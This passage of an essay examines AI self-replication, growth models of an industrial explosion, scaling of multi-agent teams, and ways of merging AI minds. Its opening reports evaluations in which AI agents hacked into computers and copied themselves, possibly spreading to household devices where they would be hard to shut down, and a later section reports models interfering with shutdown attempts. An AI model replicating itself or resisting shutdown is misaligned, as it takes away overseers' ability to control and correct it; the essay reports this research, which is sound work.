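The other report, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), covers more than 1,000 runs in which agents had to break into another computer in a test environment and start a copy of themselves there. The larger of two Alibaba models refused in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it gained control of the target computer 64% of the time, but only nine runs (19%) ended with a copy that responded. The smaller model gained control in 36% of the runs it did not refuse, but never produced a working copy.

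Copies can keep spreading only if each one makes, on average, more than one successful copy before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 19%, each copy would need at least six attempts to average more than one success, or 14 if it refused as often as the larger model did. The success rate would probably be lower against real computers with people defending them.

The newest results come from Anthropic. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled to finish. These smaller models need less hardware, and Anthropic thought they might be months away from spreading between household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, according to ABC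 News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Anthropic expected such a system to spread slowly but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

AI agents can now do all the steps of replication under favourable conditions, so the older objection that tests covered only isolated steps no longer holds for the strongest models. A program that spreads through ovens still runs on hardware that people made. It would be a serious security problem, but it would not increase the world's supply of chips.

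### Workers as a kind of capital

Economists distinguish labour, the work people do, from capital, the machines and buildings they work with. An economy can build more capital, but it can't build more people. In a standard model of output Y, with capital K and labour L:

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. After ten such doublings, capital has grown 1,024-fold but output only about tenfold, because there aren't enough people to use the machines. If the economy can also build workers, capital and labor double together, and so does output. Ten doublings then multiply output by 1,024, even with no new inventions.

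The economist Robin Hanson modelled the transition between these two situations, as Sandberg summarises. At first, computers complement human workers and make skilled people more valuable. As machine intelligence gets cheaper, it starts to replace human workers, and wages fall along with the price of computers. In Hanson's model, the economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today and doubles within months. One reason is that manufacturers can make machine workers to meet demand, while children take years to grow up. Another is that he assumes computer technology keeps improving faster than other technology. The transition would be quicker still if a faster-growing economy sped up invention, which he doesn't assume.

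In Hanson's model, the number of machine minds could quickly grow until resources were scarce, and consumption per mind would tend to fall, much as population growth kept people near subsistence in Kremer's model. Income per person might still rise, but only if people kept a constant share of the capital. Sandberg expects the same of simulated human brains, whose numbers would depend on the cost and availability of hardware. If workers can be copied, the supply of machines therefore limits growth more than the supply of people does, and the speed of growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

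### Closure and doubling time

A physical replicator must be able to make all its own parts from materials and energy in its surroundings, a property called closure. Freitas and Merkle cite Barry McMullin's warning that even a "universal" constructor may not be able to construct itself. Von Neumann avoided this problem in a later version of his design, set on a grid of cells, by considering only machines that start out inactive.

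Closure can be partial, so that a factory makes most of its own parts and imports the rest. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make all but four tonnes of a copy of itself. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 new factories and require about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts. If only 40 tonnes of those parts are available each year, at most ten new factories can be built a year, however fast each one works, and growth is no longer exponential. Chips are an obvious candidate for import because they are light and extremely hard to make.

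Clark has described a plan for industry on the Moon that starts with such a "sub-replicating" system and gradually makes more of its own parts there. It would require launching 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment. The lighter version would produce an industry about a hundredth of the size, and its benefits would arrive about eight years later.

The other important quantity is doubling time, which is how long a system takes to produce as much equipment as it started with. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates it for a whole economy in which AI and robots do all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, along with data on its equipment and buildings. The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with a single product. Let a be the share of output that production uses up, k the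 capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, the rest of the output becomes new capital, and the growth rate is:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

With a = 0.4, k = 0.8 and d = 0.1, g is 0.65 a year and the economy doubles in about 13 months. Binder's version does this for about 400 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. Von Neumann also invented this method.

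The longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one realistic cost at a time. The next table assumes that factories run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 14 months |
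| Some output going to human consumption | 26 months |

A $30,000 robot that replaces work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy as a whole takes far longer to double because it also has to make buildings, metals and machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix of output, construction accounts for about 20%, machinery for 17% and robot manufacturing for only 1.4%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 11 months in the table become 18.

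The present economy also makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder therefore expects total production to take several years to double at first. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. If a few tasks still needed people, workers freed from other tasks could do them. With one task in 20 left to people, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

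The tables give this estimate a much firmer basis than most forecasts of explosive growth, but they record dollars rather than individual parts. A dollar of electronics might buy a cable or part of an advanced chip, so showing that an economy can double its output of electronics on average doesn't prove that it can double its output of advanced chips in a year. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chipmaking could be the main bottleneck, but probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. Energy is another constraint. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold, and an economy that ran entirely on solar power and batteries would take around 18 months to double, before allowing for delays or consumption.

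The estimate also assumes the hardest part, which is AI that can do everything people can do. Binder writes that current AI is not close to this, and he calculates what would follow if it got there. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that introduced Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since he has shown that existing production methods would allow output to double every year or two if machines could do the work, but not that such machines are coming.

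### When copies also improve the design

A yearly doubling is fast but still only exponential. If every copy takes as long to make as the last, the percentage growth rate stays the same, whether the doubling time is ten minutes or ten years. Limited resources eventually slow even exponential growth. Sandberg points out that civilisation can't spread faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that.

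Hyperbolic growth requires each generation to be faster to copy or more productive than the last. In von Neumann's terms, the description must change in a way that helps the offspring reproduce. Manufacturing already has a mild form of this, because costs tend to fall as producers gain experience. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

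This estimate fits the general equation for growth, dx/dt = g·x^φ, where x is the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots doubles, φ is 2. If the number of robots must double five times for the growth rate to double once, φ is 1.2. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the number of robots would become infinite after about 1.4 years if φ is 2 and 7.2 years if φ is 1.2. With no improvement, the number would grow only about 150-fold in 7.2 years.

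Real robots would stop following that curve well before its end, because experience cannot eliminate a factory's need for energy. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that Davidson and Hadshar may have significantly underestimated the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered factory because of the energy involved. Another thought that the rate of learning should depend on the workers' intelligence, which would make experience from human industry a poor guide to superintelligent industry.

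Software can improve much faster than factories. In the earlier example, an algorithm that halved the compute each instance needs would raise the limit from one million instances to two million as soon as the operator installed it, and copying would reach the new limit in ten minutes. The speed of growth would then depend almost entirely on how often such improvements arrived. Binder leaves out these improvements by holding technology fixed, but he expects that assumption to fail before minerals run short. Within a few doublings, he argues, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and the technology they developed would transform production again. This transformation depends on whether so many minds could do useful research at the same time.

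## Many agents working as a network

Ten thousand instances of a model can translate 10,000 books in about the time one instance needs for one book. It is much less obvious that they could do 10,000 times as much research, or solve a problem that one instance never could. A group can gain by working in parallel, combining its members' judgements, or giving them different jobs, but each of these gains has a limit that extra copies do not remove.

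### Working in parallel

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the limit for parallel work. Suppose that a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and that n agents can split the rest evenly. The job then goes faster by a factor of:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If the sequential share s is 5%, ten agents finish 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred agents 16.8 times as fast, and 10,000 agents just under 20 times as fast. Adding more agents can never bring the speedup to 20, because it doesn't shorten the sequential part.

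In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, the AI researcher Chai (2026) explains the sequential part by modeling a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after agents have finished the steps it builds on. A coordinator sends an agent to any step that is ready. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a project has 1,000 equal steps and the longest chain has 50, no group can finish it more than 20 times faster than one agent. Whenever only 30 steps are ready, a 31st agent has nothing to do.

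Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. A group that can't finish one line of research any sooner can still pursue many lines at once, so Chai scores his simulations both by the share of steps the agents finish and by the best result among those steps. For AI research, the best result usually matters more. A laboratory that tests twice as many training methods has done twice the work, but its best method is rarely twice as good.

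### Combining judgements

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It states that if each judge in a group has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the judges err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each judge is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. With judges who are right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

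Copies of one model do not err independently. To see what this costs, suppose that n judges each estimate a number, with errors that average zero and have the same variance σ². The correlation ρ between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of all n estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is what a smaller group of independent judges would achieve. The size of that smaller group is:

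n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 copies are equivalent to about five independent judges. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 10,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
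| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row is close to what researchers have measured between different companies' models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough. Some events surprise every competent forecaster, which raises the correlation even if nobody has reasoned badly.

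*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoided part of this problem by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Copies of a single model differ only in their random choices and in what each has read, so their errors are probably at least as similar.

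Shared errors do less harm when a computer can check the answers, because the group then needs only one member to be right. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. Voting would be useless here because only about 1% of the answers would be right. A checker still can't help with a problem that every copy fails for the same reason.

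### Dividing the labour

Human groups gain a great deal from specialisation. Learning a field takes years, so a surgeon and an engineer together can do things neither could do alone. Specialisation also frees up time, and Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. Instances of one model have much less to gain because they all share the same training. An instance instructed to act as a biologist has no more information about biology than the others. Genewein and colleagues call this specialisation superficial and think today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

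Dividing the labour helps with attention. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and on a long job the record of its own work eventually fills that window. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, thinks this is why single agents drift on long tasks: they either focus on the details and lose sight of the goal, or the reverse. In its system, one group of agents only plans and another only carries out narrow pieces of the plan, so neither fills its context with the other's work. Cursor is explaining its own product, but even identical copies could benefit from dividing work this way.

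The drawback of a network is that its agents have to communicate. Four agents form six pairs, but 10,000 form almost 50 million, so in a large group every agent cannot talk to every other. Human organisations solve this with layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, although signals between distant machines still take time. Messages also only summarise what the sender knows, so an agent in a team has to rely on what the others chose to pass on, while an agent working alone has its whole record.

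Until recently, people also had to design the organisation. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected this to remain difficult for some time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he was wrong and calls organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Results from older models may therefore overstate how difficult coordination is.

### Teams against single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. They tried four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and merged their results, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated, and a mixture of the last two. The team percentages in the next table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

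| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall, in that order. A team turned the first steps into separate jobs and used up its budget on messages about them. Kim and colleagues also found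 that teams tended to do worse when a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

These results are weaker evidence about large numbers of copies than they seem, because Kim and colleagues held total computation constant. Each member of a team therefore got fewer steps than an agent working alone. That is the right test for a customer with a fixed budget, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that when agents serve users, the choice of a team over a single agent has to be justified. In an intelligence explosion, though, new copies would run on new chips, so total computation would grow.

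In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own full budget, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has between six and ten levels. Some copies shared notes in a common folder, with no leader or assigned roles, while others worked alone. Teams of five completed 8.0% of their games. The best of five separate agents completed 2.2%, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. Teams of three matched 13 separate agents.

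A simplified calculation shows why sharing helps so much. Suppose a game has six levels and an agent has a 30% chance of working out each one. A lone agent completes the game 0.07% of the time. If five agents play separately, at least one completes it 0.4% of the time. If the five share every solution, only one of them has to work out each level, so the team passes any given level 83% of the time and all six 33% of the time. The measured advantage was far smaller than this, probably because the copies tend to fail on the same levels.

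A single agent failed to complete the game LP85 in all 64 trials, but teams of five completed it 65% of the time. Bad luck cannot explain the difference, because even if a single agent's true success rate were 4%, at least one of five separate agents would complete the game only 18% of the time. The gains varied greatly between games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games at all, and on seven games they made slightly less progress than separate agents did.

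Park and colleagues identify two conditions for such gains. The first is enough computation. Below about 400,000 output tokens (word fragments) per agent, separate agents did better because the teams spent much of their effort on coordination. The second is a reliable signal of progress. On a set of command-line tasks without one, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Teams did very well where the signal was clear. In one such task, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

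The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how such gains change with group size in his essay *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*. Ord found that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used half as many as the lone agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time. Ten times as many agents gave the same improvement as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. Ord writes this factor as 10^λ, where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is higher when the agents interfere less with one another. A λ of 1 would mean no interference, and Ord's range corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

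At that rate, 10,000 agents would be equivalent to a single agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens. This is only an illustration, because it extends the trend through four tenfold increases, well beyond a group of four. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence, and that their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. These figures cover all use of AI, not only teams of agents, and experiments need chips as well as ideas.

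Naam's distinction is useful, but LP85 is hard to fit into it. A group that regularly solves what one agent failed to solve in 64 attempts has gained more than speed. The agents built on one another's partial successes, so the gain depends on whether a problem has partial successes they can recognise. Agents would have much less to share on a research problem that requires a single new idea and shows no sign of progress until someone has it.

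### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can form a mathematical singularity in finite time (a finite-time blow-up). According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model not available to the public. Klainerman puts the number at "as many as 10,000" and the cost of the computing at many millions of dollars.

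In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of work in total.

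People did more than choose the problem. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on it for almost a year, with much help from AI models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Even a rumour of a solution helps, because it shows where effort is likely to succeed. Buckmaster says that information about his work had reached OpenAI before it sent the first prompt. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked whether it had been trained on his sessions with OpenAI's coding tool.

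The run shows that a very large group of agents can stay organised long enough to produce a correct result on a famous problem. How much the number of agents mattered is unclear. OpenAI said it decided to try partly because of a "step change in performance" of the model itself, and a single run can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger team. A hundred agents might have found the same proof a few weeks later.

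### Collective superintelligence and identical copies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many very general domains. The group could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. Companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences, so on this account collective superintelligence would differ from them in degree. Bostrom expected such a system to do best on problems that divide easily into parts, and he distinguished it from a mind that is better in quality.

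Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the centralised version, many copies of one agent could form something like a fully automated corporation, with common goals and a shared plan. In the decentralised version, agents with different owners could trade services in a market, where prices direct their effort and no one is in charge. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, go further and argue that an intelligence explosion would be plural and social, and that the usual picture of one giant mind is almost certainly wrong. The next section discusses whether such a group would itself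 be a mind.

The main doubt about this route is whether copies of the same model would differ enough to be worth combining. Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their intelligence to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. They leave open how much a group of identical models could benefit from such diversity.

The experiment with the grid games offers a partial answer. All the agents had the same weights, but the software made them differ by requiring each to claim a numbered slot and declare an approach that no other agent had taken. An agent could adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep one variation of its own. The copies then had different experiences, which gave them different things to tell one another. In the handwriting task, they even reused ideas from one another's failed attempts.

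Differences like these come from the range of approaches that one model can think of. Teams of five copies of Sonnet 4.6 never completed 21 of the 25 games, although newer models with better weights now succeed on the benchmark easily. Adding other companies' models to a team might widen the range, but the models' errors are correlated, which suggests that this would help less than one might expect.

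## Joining many minds into one

Agents in a team exchange messages, but each keeps its own memory. The strongest claim about pooling minds is that machines could merge completely. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that two machines, or a million, can become one and then separate again, or do both at once. He listed this ability, along with precise memory, among the traditional strengths of machines.

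In 1993 Vinge wrote that a computer network might "wake up" as a single entity, and that the growing internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow. Pieces of a self could then be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that such minds might even use bandwidth to distinguish themselves from others.

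Kurzweil and Vinge both combine a claim about machines sharing knowledge with a claim about several minds merging into one. Engineers already have several ways to share knowledge between machines.

### Sharing a memory

A language model stores a set of numbers for every token, or word fragment, that it reads or writes in a key-value cache. To choose the next token, the model searches the keys, which work like index entries, for whatever is relevant and draws in the matching values, which hold the information. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that when Meta's model Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 connections to this cache, each carrying 128 numbers, or about eight million numbers in total. By contrast, another instance reading the same transcript receives only the 100 tokens of text.

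The cache can also hold plans that are not yet in the text. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line. Someone reading only the opening words, "His hunger", could not have known which rhyme was coming.

Instances can share a memory by writing notes in a common folder, as some teams of agents do, or by sharing the cache itself. In 2025 Gleb Rodionov and colleagues built Hogwild! Inference, a system in which several instances of one model write to a common cache at the same time, so each can use the others' unfinished sentences immediately. Existing reasoning models could work this way without extra training.

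The instances need identical weights, because keys and values are usable only by the model that computed them. Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a different model takes over a conversation, it has to read the transcript and build a new cache, and may settle on a different rhyme. In 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues partly overcame this limit by training a small network to translate one model's cache into another's. Pairs of models answered questions somewhat more accurately this way than by exchanging text.

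Sharing a cache also takes more computation as the group grows. If 1,000 instances each add 10,000 tokens, each instance must search ten million tokens every time it writes a new one. The instances also lose some independence, because a mistake by one immediately enters the memory they all share.

### Averaging what instances learn

A shared cache leaves the weights unchanged, so nothing in it lasts unless someone saves it. Machines can merge what they learn permanently during training. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, a list that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The gradient of an average error is the average of the separate gradients:

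g = (g₁ + g₂ + ... + gₙ)/n

A thousand machines can start with the same weights, each process an equal-sized batch of different examples, average their gradients and all make the same change to those weights. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all 1,000 batches together. This is the closest that present systems come to Kurzweil's description, and developers of large models do it at every step of training.

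Training one model on many machines at once has limits. Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook used 256 chips in 2017 to train an image-recognition model in an hour. Processing 8,192 images per step did not reduce the model's accuracy, but much larger batches did. The machines also have to exchange an enormous amount of data. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the amount by letting eight groups of machines train separately for 500 steps between exchanges. The resulting language model was as good as one trained with an exchange at every step.

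Developers can also average the weights of models that were trained separately, but this usually works only if the models started from the same weights. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two small networks on different sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average of the two was better than either network when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse when they had started from different ones.

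A small example shows why. Suppose network A computes the absolute value of x with two units. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. In network B, the two units are swapped, so it also gives the right answer for every x. But the first unit multiplies its input by 1 in A and by −1 in B, so these weights average to 0, and the same is true of the second unit. The merged network therefore outputs 0 for every x.

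A common starting model largely prevents this, because corresponding units tend to keep the same functions. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged versions of a large image model that shared a starting point but had received different final training. The resulting "model soup" scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard test, slightly more than the best single version. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed the same year that networks with different starting points can sometimes be merged if their units are first put into matching order. This worked best for very wide networks.

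Averaging loses information about the original models. The average of 3 and 7 is 5, but 4 and 6 also average to 5, so nobody can recover the two models from the merged one. Machines that join this way can separate again only if someone has kept copies of the originals.

### Training one model to imitate several

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more existing models, the teachers. It works even if the models have different designs and starting points. The student learns from the probabilities that the teachers assign to every possible answer, which contain more information than the answer alone. For example, if the teachers assign a picture of a 2 some probability of being a 3, the student also gets information about how the two digits resemble each other.

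Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this in 2015 on models that identify short pieces of recorded speech. A single model was right 58.9% of the time, and ten models together were right 61.1% of the time. A student the size of one of them reached 60.8%, keeping most of the benefit. In another experiment, a student trained on no pictures of the digit 3. After a simple correction for how rarely it guessed 3, it still recognised 98.6% of 3s.

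The student learns only what the teachers' outputs reveal on the examples the developer chose, so it will probably not acquire a memory or skill that those examples never involve. But if the teacher and student started as the same model, the student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, another copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference did not pass between models with different origins.

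Distillation and weight averaging can produce one model from ten, but it is unclear whether the ten have become the new model or it has replaced them. Philosophers have studied the same question about people.

### Fusing and dividing people

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered how two human minds might merge. The halves of a brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention, which suggests that two conscious minds result. Connecting two brains might join two minds into one. Sotala and Valpola guessed that this would take at least millions of connections, while one of the brain implants they cited had 96 electrodes.

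They expected a direct connection to produce a mind with one focus of attention. In a normal brain, different areas compete over what to represent, and each influences its neighbours until most of them represent the same thing. Two connected brains would probably settle on a common focus in the same way. To share one memory while keeping separate streams of thought, people would need an artificial extension of the brain, an "exocortex", that kept the streams from interfering with each other. A third option would be to simulate both brains on a computer and connect them in software.

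The main benefit of joining two minds would be finding connections that neither knew to look for. An economist and a physicist can explain their work to each other, but they first have to guess which parts are relevant. If they shared one memory, an idea from physics could come to mind when it was useful in economics.

Merging could also go wrong even if the technology worked. Two minds might join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might build a deliberately flawed mind for a group to absorb.

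Sotala and Valpola call the result of merging Albert and Bob "Albob". He remembers both lives and may feel that he is both men. He is both under some theories of personal identity, but under others he is a new person, and Albert and Bob no longer exist. Derek Parfit approached the problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet he has hardly suffered anything as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character rather than identity itself, and that this continuation can be a matter of degree.

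He treated fusion similarly. Compatible traits could survive together, while opposite traits of equal strength might cancel out, much as the weights of the two absolute-value networks did. On this view, someone could know everything that had happened to Albert and still find no definite answer to whether he had survived.

Merging could become common even if no one settles what it does to personal identity. Sotala and Valpola note that employers could copy a simulated worker who was only 0.1% more productive than the next best, and fill a whole profession with one person's copies. If merging made workers more productive, those who did not mind losing their identity might come to outnumber everyone else.

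### When a group is an agent

A group can act as a unit without merging its members' minds. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those goals based on what it represents. They argue that a company or a court can meet this description. But a group's opinions cannot simply be those of its majority.

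Suppose three instances of a model must decide whether to adopt a new training method. They agree to adopt it only if it is both faster and reliable, but each has seen different experiments.

| | Is it faster? | Is it reliable? | Should we adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each instance's answers are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers to every question if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives each member equal influence and treats all the questions alike. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether the method is faster and whether it is reliable, then deducing the decision from those two answers. But it will then adopt a method that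 two of its three members think it should reject. The problem can arise even among instances with identical weights, because they can disagree if they have seen different evidence.

Goals offer another way to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility, uses the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each is happy whenever either gets what she wants, one twin can take the blame while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

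There is slight evidence that some AI models care about their copies in this way. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. These models were more likely to interfere when told that the computer held their only copy. That may show concern for copies, but the prompt was also more dramatic, which could have had the same effect.

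### How many minds are 1,000 instances?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model for a week on 125 servers, eight on each. All have the same weights and behave as the same helpful assistant. Each works for a different client in one long conversation and cannot read the others' notes. The last column of the next table shows the counts if 25 of the servers load a newer model midweek, which continues their 200 conversations.

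| What counts as one mind | Number of minds | Number if 200 conversations change model |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | 2 |
| A server running a particular model | 125 | 150 |
| A particular model in one conversation | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| A conversation, whichever models run it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A character, as one model plays it | 1 | 2 |
| A set of common goals | 1 or 1,000 | 1 or 1,000 |

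Philosophers have defended several of these answers. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the AI with a thread of conversation and its memory, so the mind can survive a change of model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also allows this, because it attributes the mind to the character in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model probably brings a new mind, since the new model replaces everything in the cache. Moving the same model to another server matters less, because the model rebuilds almost exactly the same cache there. They also take seriously the idea of counting minds by character, partly because researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that control its character across many topics.

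Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of a model's processing are too loosely connected for any mind to last through a conversation. If each step had its own mind, each of the company's 1,000 instances would produce a new mind with every token.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, distinguish the number of selves from the number of beings whose interests might count. They define a functional self by the memories, beliefs and goals that a system treats as its own and uses to guide its actions. When someone copies an agent 1,000 times, there is at first one such self running in 1,000 places, but each copy is already a separate candidate for moral concern. The copies gradually become different selves as their experiences differ.

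"One mind" therefore has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen what to count. The most useful question for predicting what the group can do is what its members share. The company's instances have the same skills, but a fact that a client tells one of them may not be available to the others.

If each of the 1,000 instances learns ten facts during the week, the group knows 10,000 facts, which form almost 50 million pairs. Each instance can compare only its own ten facts, which form 45 pairs, so the whole group can examine at most 45,000 pairs, or less than 0.1% of the total. With a shared memory, the instances could compare any pair, although they would still need a way to find the few that matter.

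Yoshizawa and Kanai propose another test, in which they would edit an agent's memory so that a promise it made appears to be someone else's, then check whether it still keeps the promise when doing so interferes with its other goals. They have not run the experiment, but they suggest that similar methods could show whether a group treats past actions as its own. If each of the 1,000 instances would keep a promise made by any other, they would be acting as one in a way that shared weights alone do not guarantee.

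### Acting as one and being one subject

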